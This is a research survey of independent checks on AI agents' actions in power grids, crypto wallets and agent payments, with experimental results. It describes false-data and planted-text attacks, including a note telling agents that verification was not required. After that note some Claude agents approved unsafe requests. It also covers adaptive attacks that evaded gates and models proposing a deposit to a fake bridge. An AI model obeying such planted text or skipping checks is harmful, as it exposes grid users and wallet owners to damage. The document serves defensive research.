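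The twin with bad-data tests approved 95% of the unsafe requests in the false-data cases. Without the attack, it would have rejected 99% of them. The attack typically raised the sum in the bad-data test by 0.9, and triggering an alarm would have taken an increase of about 30. The full independent gate approved 3.1% of the same requests (95% interval: 1.3% to 7.3%) and none that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

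Wider safety margins did much worse. A 0.5% margin rejected about half of the safe requests and still approved 71% of the unsafe ones, because the attacker knew the margin and adjusted the false data to it. A 1% margin rejected every safe request because all of them in this test were within 1% of the limit. A real operator would have fewer safe requests rejected, but an attacker who knew the margin could still adjust the false data to it.

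Reading the solar data again failed because the attacker controlled the channel, so the second reading contained the same false values. In December 2025, nine government agencies listed safeguards for AI systems that change industrial control logic. Their list, in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), includes safety thresholds, "alternative sensor output" and points where a person can intervene. Xia's results suggest that a threshold is a poor substitute for another sensor, and that the other sensor needs a separate channel.

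The independent gate rejected 22% of safe requests, most of them very close to the limit. The meter check alone rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% below it. Reading more meters made the gate safer but increased false rejections, because each extra reading was another chance for meter error to push the result over the limit. With one meter, the full gate approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved 0.2% and rejected 37%.

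When this check wrongly rejects a request, a person has to review it while some solar power goes unused. That seems acceptable when an attack is plausible, especially since an operator could use the check only for requests near the limit. But on-demand meter readings take minutes, so the method doesn't suit decisions that must be made faster.

### The same readings inside the estimator

An operator could instead add the meter readings to the state estimator, which would combine them with the other evidence. To compare this with the direct meter check, Xia set both gates to reject 10% of safe requests in half of the cases and tested them on the other half. In the test cases, the estimator approved 31.9% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8.4%. Both gates rejected 15–18% of safe requests, more than the intended 10%, but their false rejection rates did not differ significantly.

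The estimator did worse because it combined the four untampered readings with many other measurements. The four readings typically removed only 16% of the error the attack had introduced at those meters. If the attack has lowered the estimate from 1.041 to 1.035, removing 16% of that error gives about 1.036. The predicted result is then 1.048, and the gate still approves the request.

Giving all the solar data much less weight in the estimator reduced its unsafe approvals to 10.4%, which was not clearly different from 8.4%. This works if the operator knows in advance which channel to distrust. When the attacker controlled only the installations that made the request, the adjusted estimator's rate of unsafe approvals was 8.1 percentage points lower than the direct check's, because the estimator could use genuine data from the other installations.

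### Attacks aimed at each gate

The attacker in these tests had designed the false data to fool the ordinary gate, so the 3.1% may be too optimistic if an attacker knows about the independent gate. Xia therefore let the attacker choose the most effective of 18 candidate attacks against each gate. The attacker knew the gates' settings and which meters they would read, but not the readings.

This exposed a serious flaw in the meter check. The check replaced the estimated voltage with a reading, but it still used the twin's predicted rise, which the twin calculated partly from the falsified solar data. The best attacks now got 87% of unsafe requests past the independent gate and 98% past the estimator with meter readings. Xia corrected the flaw by calculating the rise from the caps the operator had set, which the attacker couldn't change. Attacks aimed at each gate then got 20% of unsafe requests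 past the independent gate, 78% past the estimator with meter readings, and 36% past the estimator that gave solar data less weight.

These results come from 300 new cases, 143 of them unsafe. Most of the independent gate's remaining failures were small. In the 39 cases where the request would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, the gate approved the request 1.7% of the time, compared with 43% for the estimator with meter readings. The 20% is only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, because a different attack might work better than any of the 18. The flaw is probably the more useful finding for a firm that builds its own gate, because one forgotten input from the shared data was enough to defeat an otherwise independent check.

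### Wrong records without an attacker

Distribution lines often carry power on three wires, or phases, and a small solar installation usually connects to one of them. If the records list the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. In these cases, the twin with bad-data tests approved 42% of unsafe requests, and the independent gate reduced this to 12%.

The smart meters helped less than they did against false solar data, because the operator used the same records to determine which phase each meter was on, so an accurate reading could be matched to the wrong wire. The trial step revealed some of these errors because it measures how the grid responds. It missed others mainly when the gate used the smaller step, which made the discrepancy hard to tell from random meter error.

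The trial step is also a real action, and it took the voltage over the limit in 0.1% of runs with a wrong phase record. It never did so when the data was correct.

Other record errors did less harm. When a line's resistance to current was 60% higher than recorded, the full independent gate reduced unsafe approvals from 24% to 10%. Bad-data tests detected large errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, and the gates that used these tests approved no unsafe requests in those cases. But with the switch error, the twin with bad-data tests also rejected every safe request, and would have kept doing so until somebody corrected the record.

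### A second model or a second source

The tests of argument checks did not establish whether a firm should use a different language model as the checker. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the benefit of a different model with that of a different data source. Its 2,880 simulated scenarios involved office software rather than a grid, with actions such as restarting a job, changing access rights or altering a database. In many, the agent's data was out of date.

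Two checks had to agree before an action could run. The first always used a copy of data from the same original source as the agent's data. The second used either the same model or a different one, and data from either the same source or an independent one. The table gives the share of unsafe actions approved.

| Second check | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
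| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the data source reduced unsafe approvals by 41 percentage points, while changing the model reduced them by 11. Taking a majority vote of three checks by the same model on the same data did not help. The vote allowed an unsafe action in 33.3% of all scenarios, compared with 33.2% for a single check.

An independent source helped only if it was correct. When every source was out of date, even a different model with a different source approved 41.4% of unsafe actions. With two different models, using an independent source instead of the same one also lowered the share of scenarios that ended safely without a person's help from 40.6% to 27.5%, because the models rejected more safe actions.

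Zheng and colleagues also tried showing the evidence to the agent instead of using it to block the action. They let the agent reconsider each of 192 unsafe proposals once. After the agent saw data from its original source, 92.2% of the proposals were still unsafe, compared with 69.8% after it saw independent data. Even with independent data, most of the unsafe actions would still have run without a gate to block them.

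All of these models were small enough to run on a laptop, and stronger ones might use the evidence better. The result also did not carry over to a set of questions about financial documents, where the checking models could not do the task well enough to benefit from correct data. One rejected every answer, and the other approved 17% of unsafe answers with the corrupted data and 20% with the correct data.

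### Agents that could read the meters themselves

Xia also tested whether language models would look for independent evidence without being told to. Three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, acted as the operator's agent. They could run the state estimator and the twin, read up to 12 smart meters, make one trial step, and approve, reduce, reject or escalate a request. The test had 50 cases with correct data, 50 with false solar data and 50 with wrong phase records. The false-data cases had two versions, one with smaller changes that were harder to notice.

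Xia expected the agents to fail in the same way as the ordinary gate because they had the same estimate and twin. A simple script that relied on the estimate and twin approved every unsafe request in the false-data cases. But the agents read smart meters in 89–100% of runs, noticed that the voltages were higher than estimated, and reduced, rejected or escalated the requests. None of the 174 unsafe requests with false data led to a voltage violation.

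Xia then added a note in which the company that managed the solar installations told the agent that verification was not required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the installations that had made the request and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. In 69 runs with unsafe requests, wrong phase records caused five more violations, four by Haiku and one by Sonnet.

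That makes eight violations in 330 runs with unsafe requests. Xia applied the independent gate to the same decisions, and it prevented seven of the violations, including all three that followed the note. The difference is statistically significant when the models are combined (p = 0.016), but not for any single model. The gate barely reduced the amount of safe solar power released, because the agents were already cautious. Without the gate, they released 68–76% of the power in safe requests with correct data, while the script that trusted the estimate released 96% with the gate.

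Written instructions were a poor substitute for the gate. In the cases with wrong phase records, the models caused seven violations with the checking procedure in their instructions, compared with five without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A script that followed the procedure exactly still caused six violations in 23 unsafe requests, so the instructions themselves had gaps.

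The agents' habit of checking may not carry over to other work. The tools in this study included a list of meters, and every result had a label showing its source, which probably encouraged the agents to compare sources. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In another study it cites, agents reported 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible but wrong values.

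### Voluntary and mandatory checks

In the last experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent gate as a tool. In the voluntary version, the agent could use the tool or ignore it, and the simulated grid carried out whatever the agent decided. In the mandatory version, the grid carried out an approval only if the tool had verified the exact output caps being approved. Both versions used the same cases and meter readings, and each included 164 runs with an unsafe request. All the runs with false data also contained the note that discouraged verification.

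| Agent | Runs in which it used the voluntary check | Violations, voluntary | Violations, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 | 14 |
| Script that never used the check | 0% | 72 | 0 |

Making the check mandatory did not reduce the two models' violations, and the small increases could easily be due to chance. The models already used the voluntary check in nearly every run, so requiring it could change little. All but one of their violations followed approvals that the tool had verified. The exception was a trial step that itself went slightly over the limit. Nearly all the violations involved wrong phase records, where the tool was weakest.

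The smaller trial step was again a problem, since 44 of the 135 proposals that the tool verified after a quarter step were unsafe, compared with one of the 119 it verified after a half step. This may be partly because the gate used the quarter step in cases that were already closer to the limit. Even so, a more accurate check would probably have helped these two models more than a stricter requirement to use the check.

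The mandatory version prevented all 72 of the script's violations, but it also blocked every safe request because the script never asked for the required verification. Enforcement therefore limits the harm from a careless or manipulated agent to errors that the gate misses. For the two models, enforcement reduced the safe power released by only about 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet, and neither drop was statistically significant.

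The counts are too small to show how often a note like this would mislead an agent. Haiku's two failures in 29 requests are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 22%. All the models came from one company, the study used one simulated feeder, and the attackers didn't adapt to the agents' checks. For instance, an attacker who knew which meters Sonnet tends to read might have found a more effective attack than a one-sentence note.

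## Wallet experiments in which conditions change after the dry run

In Xia's tests, the gate started from false data. A gate with perfect data can also approve a harmful action if the system changes after the check, a problem called state drift. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how drift affects language-model agents in general. An agent reads an inbox or a calendar in one step, then acts in a later step as if nothing had changed. Blockchains are convenient for studying drift because anyone can alter the real state seconds after a dry run on a forked copy.

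### The wait between signing and execution

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, a large public blockchain, also stores smart contracts, which are programs that can hold money and run when somebody sends them a transaction. With an ordinary wallet, anyone who has the secret key can sign a transaction and spend everything. A smart-contract wallet is a program on the ledger, so its owner can add conditions that transactions must meet. Mistakes are costly because nobody can reverse a transaction once it is final (Algithami, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, 2026).

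Many wallets simulate a transaction on a forked copy of the ledger and show the expected result before the user signs. *ChainClaw* (2026), a design for blockchain agents, requires this simulation and makes the agent plan again if the outcome looks unsafe.

A signed transaction then waits to enter a block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to the ledger together. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and other transactions can run first and change the result. The signature fixes only the instructions, and the forum proposal *EIP-draft* points out that nothing in Ethereum's rules ties their result to the simulation. *TxT* (2023) describes an earlier preview tool that told users, before they sent a tested transaction, whether it would still run identically on the live ledger. The tool couldn't account for changes after sending.

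ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports a theft that relied on the blockchain's state changing after the simulation. The preview showed the user receiving a tiny amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, but the real transaction emptied the wallet of 143.45 ether, worth about $460,895. The user signed about 30 seconds after the state changed, so a new simulation just before signing would probably have revealed the theft. ScamSniffer, which makes wallet security software, recommends refreshing simulations this way, though that wouldn't help if the state changed after the user signed.

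### How Proof-Gated Signing checks a swap

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, preprint, September 2026) proposes testing the result again when the transaction executes. A gate holds the signing key and sets post-conditions, which a smart-contract wallet enforces. If these conditions do not hold after the transaction has run, the wallet undoes everything the transaction did.

Suppose an agent wants to swap 10,000 USDC, a token designed to be worth $1, for WETH, a token worth one ether. The gate's price feed lists WETH at $2,500, so a swap without any costs would bring in 4 WETH. The gate and the wallet then take five steps:

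1. **Dry run.** The gate runs the swap on a forked copy of the ledger and reads the effects. The wallet loses 10,000 USDC and gains 3.97 WETH. The missing 0.03 WETH, worth $75, covers the exchange's fee and the trade's own effect on the price.
2. **Fixed rules.** The gate refuses the transaction if it pays a person who isn't on an approved list, leaves an unapproved program with permission to spend the wallet's tokens, gives away a contract that the wallet owns, or moves tokens that have no listed price.
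3. **Value policy.** The loss may be at most 3% of the value sent out, plus $25. Since listed prices can be slightly wrong, the policy must hold for every price within 0.5% of the listed one.
4. **Minimum outcomes.** The gate sets a floor for each balance. The wallet may spend no more than 10,000 USDC, must receive at least 99% of the simulated WETH, and may not lose any other asset that the gate tracks. The gate then tests whether every outcome that meets these floors would also satisfy the value policy.
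5. **Execution.** The gate signs the transaction together with the floors. The wallet records its balances, runs the swap, compares the new balances with the floors, and cancels the swap if any balance is too low.

For the third and fourth steps, the gate uses a solver, a program that looks for prices and outcomes that would break the policy. If the solver proves that none exist, the policy holds throughout the range. Ghosh acknowledges that this policy doesn't need a solver, because the worst case always lies at the edge of the range. In this swap, the worst case is USDC worth 0.5% more than listed, WETH worth 0.5% less, and a receipt exactly at the floor:

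```
floor:     3.97 × 0.99                                = 3.9303 WETH
loss:      10,000 × $1.005  −  3.9303 × $2,487.50     = about $273
allowed:   3% × $10,050  +  $25                       = about $327
```

The loss is within the limit, so the gate signs the transaction. If the price then moves so that only 3.7 WETH would arrive, the wallet cancels the whole transaction, keeps its 10,000 USDC, and loses only the network fee. Without the floor, the swap would lose $750 at the listed price.

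When the 1% tolerance would allow too large a loss, the gate tries again without it. For example, if the dry run had produced 3.93 WETH, a floor 1% lower would have allowed a loss of about $372 at the worst prices. The gate would instead require the full 3.93 WETH, and any smaller amount would cancel the swap.

Exchanges on Ethereum already let the sender set a minimum amount to receive. But here the agent is the sender, and in several of Ghosh's tests a misled agent had set the minimum to zero. The minimum also covers only the token being bought, so it wouldn't detect an extra transfer hidden in the same transaction.

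### What the theorem covers

Ghosh proves that if the wallet completes a transaction, the result satisfies the value policy for every price in the band, however the ledger changed after the dry run. The wallet measures its balances before and after the swap within a single transaction, and no other transaction can run in between. So if the transaction completes, the balances meet the floors, and the solver has already shown that any result that meets them satisfies the policy. The theorem also covers the wallet's other checks at execution: the amounts that approved payees receive, spending permissions, and the ownership of the wallet's contracts.

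Rafy's guarantee for the power grid requires the predicted state to equal the real one. Ghosh's theorem doesn't require this for balances, because the wallet tests the real result. This test works only because Ethereum can undo a transaction that fails partway. A grid operator can't undo the opening of a breaker in the same way, because power flows shift as soon as it opens.

The theorem still depends on several trusted parts:

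- **The signing key.** Only the gate may hold it. Ghosh's wallet also has a function that runs transactions without the checks, and an agent with the key could use that instead.
- **The programs.** The gate and the wallet must work as described.
- **The tokens.** Each tracked token must report balances truthfully.
- **The prices.** The true price of each asset must lie within 0.5% of the listed one. If the feed still listed WETH at $2,500 after the market had fallen to $2,300, the gate would see a loss of $75 in the example swap, but the real loss would be $869.
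- **The policy.** It must describe what the owner wants.

Ghosh's gate doesn't count money that reaches an approved payee as a loss if the amount is within that payee's limit, which was $20,000 for one payee in the tests. Only an argument check could catch an overpayment within the limit, as with the mistaken payment to Harlow Print.

The wallet also can't enforce every rule at execution. Only the dry run can reveal ether that another contract sends to somebody during the transaction, so drift could still cause such a payment. The same is true of spending permissions that never appeared in the dry run. The theorem doesn't cover assets without a simple balance, such as some investment positions.

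### Results in 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the method on a simulated blockchain with a wallet holding about $1.85 million. The 260 test scenarios covered 14 harmful types and 12 harmless types, with ten variants of each. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, an attacker gained money, money was destroyed, or the wallet lost ownership of its vault, a contract that stores some of its funds.

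The allowlist in the table permits only approved contracts, functions and recipients. "Simulation alone" is the same gate without post-conditions.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Harmless scenarios completed (of 120) | Total harmful losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation alone | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
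| Full method without receipt checks | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Full method | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, conditions changed between the check and the execution. Simulation alone approved all 50, and the allowlist stopped only ten. With the full method, attackers gained nothing in all 50.

In 30 of the 50 cases, the wallet would have received much less than in the dry run, so its balance fell below a set minimum and the wallet cancelled the transaction. In another ten, the wallet sent the right amount, but the payee would have received only 10–70% of it because the attacker took the rest. The wallet's balance was as expected, and only the check on the amount the payee received revealed the problem. When Ghosh removed that check, all ten payments went through.

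In the last ten drift scenarios, the attacker could read the floors before the transaction ran and move the price as far as the floors allowed. Without a defence, this attacker made between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. With the floors in place, the attacker could not make a profit, partly because they had to pay trading fees. Lower fees or a larger tolerance could make the attack profitable. In general, an attacker who knows the floor may be able to take up to roughly the tolerance, which is about $99 in the example swap.

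The full method's advantage over simulation alone depends heavily on how many drift scenarios Ghosh included. Each prevented 81 of the 90 harmful scenarios without drift. Post-conditions made a difference only in the other 50 scenarios, 36% of the total. If drift made up 5% of attacks and the other attacks kept the same mix, simulation alone would prevent 85.5% and the full method 90.5%.

The allowlist prevented all 90 harmful scenarios without drift, because each involved a contract or recipient that wasn't on the list. A firm could use both defences, which together would have stopped all 140 harmful scenarios but kept the allowlist's 20 false rejections. An attack through an approved contract could still get past the allowlist.

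Ghosh designed both the method and the scenarios, and warns that the 93.6% figure doesn't estimate the method's real-world performance. The test measures harm by what the attackers gained rather than by whether a transaction broke the policy, which makes it less circular than Rafy's comparison with a correct model. A second run of all the scripted tests gave identical results, but it used the same code, so it shows only that the software behaves consistently.

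An audit of the first draft found a more serious problem. The gate counted each payment as the amount the agent meant to send, not the amount the payee received. If a payee received $4,000 of a $10,000 payment and the attacker took the rest, the gate recorded a $10,000 payment and no loss. The solver's reasoning was sound, but it relied on a wrong definition of a payment, much as Rashie's proofs about orders would be undermined by a mistranslated rule. Ghosh corrected the definition and added the ten scenarios in which payees receive less than the agent meant to send. The audit also found that no drift attack had been designed with the defence in mind, which led to the scenarios where the attacker knows the floors.

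### Small losses and session budgets

The full method failed to prevent nine harmful scenarios, all of the same type. The agent made 20 to 30 swaps, each losing about 1.8% to the attacker. The value policy allows a loss of this size because honest trades also have costs. Its fixed $25 allowance permits proportionally larger losses on small trades, such as about $40, or 8%, on a $500 swap.

Limits on single transactions can't cap the total loss, so Ghosh's gate also adds up the losses in each session and refuses any transaction that could take the total above $5,000. In the nine scenarios, the attacker gained $4,530 to $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 across the scenarios of this type without a defence. But the total resets with every session, so an attacker who could exploit ten sessions might take nearly $50,000.

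A session budget also restricts honest use, since it counts ordinary fees as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, and the gate accepted 183 of the 200. It refused nine because the budget had run out, which happened in three sessions after 23 to 31 transactions. It refused four large swaps because they would break the 3% rule in the worst case, and the remaining four transactions would have failed anyway. Ghosh suggests increasing the budget with trading volume.

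These results assume that other traders keep the exchange's prices in line with the price feed. Without that correction, the gate accepted only 155 of the 200 transactions, because the simulated exchange's prices moved away from the fixed feed and honest trades began to look like losses.

### False rejections, delay and cost

In the main test, the full method rejected three of the 120 harmless transactions, a false rejection rate of 2.5% (95% interval 0.9% to 7.1%). All three were swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000, with real costs of 2.2% to 2.6%. These costs are below the 3% limit, but the gate has to allow for errors in both prices. Under the worst errors it allows for, a $100,000 swap breaks the limit once its cost exceeds about 2.05%.

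The 2.5% comes from a test that left out some useful transactions, such as deposits to a bridge, a service that moves tokens to another blockchain. The wallet sends the tokens and receives nothing back in the same transaction, so the gate treats a deposit to a genuine bridge as a loss and refuses it. The owner could add trusted bridges to an approved list, but spotting a fake bridge would then depend on the quality of that list.

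The check took a median of 0.16 seconds and at most 0.51 seconds, well under the 12 seconds between Ethereum blocks. The experiments used a copy of the ledger on the same machine, and a remote copy would add some delay.

The wallet's extra work raised the computation needed for a typical transaction by 46%. Ethereum's price for computation varies with demand, and Ghosh estimates that the extra work would cost between $0.10 and $3.08 over a range of prices. An attacker can also waste the owner's money by repeatedly changing conditions so that transactions fail, since the wallet pays the network fee even when it cancels a transaction.

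### A language model as the judge

Ghosh also asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to review transactions from 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The model received the user's task and a readable version of each call. In a second test, it also received the dry run's results.

The judge prevented 58.3% of the harmful scenarios both with and without the simulation, while the full method prevented 93.3% of the same set. With the simulation, the judge prevented more scenarios of some types and fewer of others. The table shows how many of the five scenarios of each type it prevented.

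| What would happen | Judge alone | Judge with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange pays almost nothing, in the dry run and afterwards | 1 | 5 |
| An exchange pays normally in the dry run, then takes the money | 3 | 0 |
| The market price worsens after the check | 5 | 4 |
| A token withholds much of a sale after the check | 0 | 0 |
| A fake bridge sends the deposit to the attacker | 0 | 0 |

The simulation helped when the dry run showed the loss. But when the exchange changed only after the check, the clean result seems to have made the judge more likely to approve the attack. The judge approved it in two of five cases without the simulation and in all five with it. Three changed verdicts could easily be due to chance, and a different model or prompt might behave differently. Still, a reviewer could reasonably read a clean preview as evidence of safety, so a firm that shows reviewers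 a preview should also tell them when the simulation ran and what could have changed since.

The judge was good at spotting risks that had not yet caused any loss. Without the simulation, it objected to all five large swaps in which the agent had set no minimum and the price later worsened. It also refused all five harmless swaps without a minimum, which a cautious human reviewer might do too. With the simulation, it approved four of the five harmless swaps, and its approval rate across all harmless scenarios rose from 85% to 98%.

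In a smaller test, Claude Opus and Claude Haiku operated the wallet themselves in 20 runs, 12 of which included misleading text. The models resisted most of the attacks, but both proposed a deposit to the fake bridge, which the gate blocked. The models knew that the blockchain was a research simulation, which may have made them more careful than they would be with real money.

### How often conditions change in live traffic

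Ghosh didn't measure how often real transactions drift, and calls this the most valuable next step. Two studies provide some evidence.

Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, re-ran about 42 million transactions from September 2025 on older states of Ethereum and of Base, a faster blockchain built on top of it. They compared the values each transaction wrote in the re-run with those it originally wrote to the ledger. Even on the state just before the transaction's block, an average of 21% of the values differed on Ethereum and 32% on Base. On a state 20 blocks older, which is about four minutes on Ethereum and 40 seconds on Base, the averages were 40% and 57%.

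Drift is therefore common, but most of it may be harmless. A swap that returns a fraction of a cent less counts as a changed value, just like one that empties the wallet. On Ethereum, at least half of the transactions wrote the same values when re-run on the state just before their block. Transactions on exchanges and lending services changed more often than average, which matters for agents that trade.

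Canidio and Pahari (2025), in *Becoming Immutable*, measured changes in price. Several firms compete to assemble each Ethereum block, so the same swap can appear in many candidate blocks, with different transactions ahead of it in each. They collected 15,097 losing blocks from eight minutes in December 2024 and simulated each one.

For half of the swaps, at least two-thirds of the simulated prices were within 0.043% of that swap's average. A 1% tolerance would easily allow changes this small. But for 7% of swaps, at least a third of the prices were more than 1% from the average. Some of these differences would have favoured the user, so the study doesn't show how many swaps Ghosh's wallet would have cancelled.

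Canidio and Pahari also found that 21% of users' transactions appeared in a losing candidate block but not in the winning one, so those transactions had to wait at least one more block. Because a longer wait allows more drift, a gate needs to allow for the chance that its transaction will miss the next block. The data came from a short period and a single service that passes blocks to the network, so these percentages may not apply to Ethereum as a whole.

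### Checking results in Ethereum itself

Ghosh's wallet checks only the balances and permissions that its gate lists. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), a draft change to Ethereum, would allow broader checks. A transaction could carry an assertion, a small program that runs last and can read the changes the transaction made to balances, stored data and code. If the assertion fails, Ethereum discards the transaction's effects but still charges the fee. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) reported that it was exploring optional assertions of this kind and working to make wallet simulations more reliable.

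An assertion could, for example, reject any change to the owner's tokens other than the expected one, so the owner wouldn't have to predict every way of losing money. But Forshtat and colleagues warn that an assertion that checks too little may give users a false sense of security. An assertion also shouldn't use a price looked up after the swap to judge whether the swap was fair, because the swap may have moved that price. They recommend fixing such values when the user signs, as Ghosh's gate does with its floors.

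An assertion applies only to the transaction that includes it. If a user requests a withdrawal that completes the next day, or sends tokens to another blockchain, the assertion can't test the final result because it comes later. It also can't stop somebody from using a spending permission the owner granted earlier, because that person can spend the money in a separate transaction that doesn't include the assertion.

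## Contract tests of payments that permit more than they display

Agents that pay for things online often sign messages that another party submits to a blockchain. A gate for these payments must determine everything a message permits, which may be much more than the payment the buyer intended.

### From a mandate to a signed object

Two protocols cover different parts of such a purchase. AP2, which Google publishes, uses a document called a mandate to record what the buyer has approved. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two ways to approve a purchase. A buyer who is present approves the finished order, while one who is away approves limits in advance, and the agent later signs an order that must fall within them. The approval screen and every check of the mandate must run on ordinary code, without a language model.

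AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a buyer can set, including allowed merchants, a price range, a total budget and a range of dates. It identifies a merchant by details such as a name and a website, and it gives prices in whole cents, so 27999 means $279.99. One of its examples mixes up the units by setting a maximum of 100.50, although the definition requires a whole number of cents. Software that accepted this value could read the limit as about one dollar.

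x402, which began at Coinbase, handles the payment itself. When an agent requests a paid web page or service, the seller's server replies with the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms. As x402's *Exact* explains for fixed-price purchases, the seller sets the price, the network and the address to pay, and the buyer signs for exactly that amount. A facilitator, a service that verifies and submits payments for the seller, then settles the payment.

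The current version of x402 dates from December 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*. The Linux Foundation took over the protocol in July 2026 (Salivio, *Linux Foundation launches x402 Foundation with 40 members*, 2026). Most of its payments are tiny. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted about 75 million payments worth $24 million over 30 days in July, an average of roughly 32 cents each, according to iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026).

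*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies the step between the two protocols. The mandate names a merchant and a sum of money, but the wallet signs an object made of addresses and token amounts. The code of the smart contract that receives the object determines what the object permits.

### A $25 permit

In their example, a person asks an agent to buy a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte by Friday, for at most 25 USDC on the Base network. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit, a message that lets somebody else spend the owner's tokens. Every field in the permit matches the request: the shop's address, 25 USDC, the USDC contract on Base, and a Friday deadline.

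The permit's deadline limits only when somebody can submit it. Once the token contract has received the permit, the shop has an allowance, which is a right to move up to 25 USDC from the buyer's wallet to any address. The allowance has no end date, so a thief who steals the shop's key next month can use whatever remains of it.

A simulation of the permit correctly shows no change in the buyer's balance. The token contract records how much each address owns and, separately, how much each address may spend on someone else's behalf. Submitting the permit changes only the second record, called the allowance. The balance falls when somebody uses the allowance in a later transaction.

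The permit can't cost the buyer more than 25 USDC, and if the shop collects its money at once, nothing remains for a thief to take. None of the standard AP2 and x402 payment paths that You et al. list involves a permit that names the shop, so an agent would request one only by mistake or because a dishonest seller or planted text had misled it.

### Authority closure

The authority closure of a signed object, as You and colleagues define it, is the set of all sequences of transfers out of the owner's wallet that an attacker could cause with that object and no other signature from the owner. The attacker may control the agent, the shop and the facilitator, and may choose when to submit the object, how often to try, and how to split the amount.

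A mandate also defines a set of sequences. It allows a sequence if every transfer uses the right chain and asset, goes to an approved payee and happens within the approved period, and if the amounts add up to no more than the cap. The object is acceptable only if:

```
authority closure of the object  ⊆  sequences the mandate allows
```

The closure of the coffee permit includes a transfer of 25 USDC to the shop on Thursday, which the mandate allows, but also a transfer of 25 USDC to a thief the following month, which it forbids. The permit therefore fails, because one forbidden sequence is enough, however unlikely it is.

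Three common checks can accept an object that fails this test. One compares the displayed fields with the mandate, which misses what the contract does with those fields. In the coffee example, the wallet would display "Friday" correctly, but the contract uses the date for a different purpose than the buyer expects.

A facilitator compares the signature with the seller's own requirements. If a dishonest seller requests payment to a look-alike address, a signature that pays that address will match. The check helps an honest seller confirm that the payment will succeed, but it gives the buyer no independent protection because the facilitator never receives the mandate.

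A simulation tests only one of the sequences in the closure. x402 also accepts delegations, which let another party make a smart-contract wallet carry out certain actions, and its specification requires the facilitator to verify them by simulation alone. A successful simulation shows that the delegation can pay the shop the right amount, but not whether it could also pay the shop twice or pay somebody else. Repeating the simulation just before execution helps against state drift, but it wouldn't reveal these extra transfers, because they are possible without any change in state.

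### What the Closure checker computes

You et al. built Closure, a checker that runs in the wallet before the wallet signs anything. Closure can't list every possible sequence of transfers, so it summarises them in a footprint of five items: the chain, the asset, the possible recipients, the largest total amount and the period in which transfers can happen. It accepts an object only if all five items fall within the mandate.

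The table compares the coffee permit with a transfer authorisation, which x402 uses by default for USDC. The authorisation in this example takes effect now and expires on Friday.

| | Mandate | Transfer authorisation | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Base | Base | Base |
| Asset | USDC | USDC | USDC |
| Recipients | The shop | The shop | Any address |
| Largest total | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Period | Now until Friday | Now until Friday | From now, with no end |
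| Verdict | | Accept | Reject for recipients and period |

The token contract sends an authorised transfer only to the signed address, only once and only within the signed period. Changing the permit's values wouldn't make it acceptable, because it has no field for the final recipient or for when the allowance ends. You et al. prove that an object that lets others move tokens can satisfy this kind of mandate only if it fixes the recipients, caps the total and keeps the transfers within the approved period.

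Closure's verdict on a delegation depends on the attached conditions. Suppose the buyer approves $25 in total over seven days, and the agent requests a delegation limited to $25 a day. The delegation permits $175 over the seven days, so Closure rejects it. A condition that names the shop as recipient can also be insufficient. If the delegation still lets its holder create allowances, the shop can receive an allowance and then send the money anywhere.

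Some footprints depend on a contract that the object names. Permit2, a shared contract that moves many kinds of token, can accept a signature that contains the shop's address and names another contract as the spender. When that spender is x402's own contract, it sends the money to the shop's address. A look-alike contract could accept the same type of signature, ignore the address and send the money elsewhere. Closure therefore keeps a registry of contracts with trusted code. It treats any other contract as able to send the money to anyone, so it rejects any object that names one.

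When a contract is missing from an outdated registry, Closure can become less convenient but not less safe. You et al. claim that an outdated registry never makes Closure less safe, but a registered contract may have an undiscovered flaw, and Closure would trust it anyway. Cantina's outside audit of x402's Permit2 contracts found, for instance, that they accepted settlements of zero, which use up a signature without paying anyone. Cantina rated the problem low-severity, but it shows that the code behind such a registry needs its own review.

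### Results for 2,130 objects

You et al. tested Closure by generating 2,130 signed objects of 13 types, each with its own mandate for $1 to $500. Some were correct, and others had look-alike addresses, the wrong currency, cents read as dollars, late deadlines or two signatures for one payment.

They then ran the contracts on a local test blockchain and attacked each object with programs of up to eight steps, which could submit the object, move the clock forward, spend an allowance and try again. The team ran 62,979 programs, including 42,600 with randomly chosen steps. They labelled an object unauthorised if any program moved the owner's tokens outside the mandate. This gave 1,680 unauthorised objects and 450 authorised ones. The behaviour of the contract code determined these labels, whereas Rafy labelled grid commands with the same model that the gate used.

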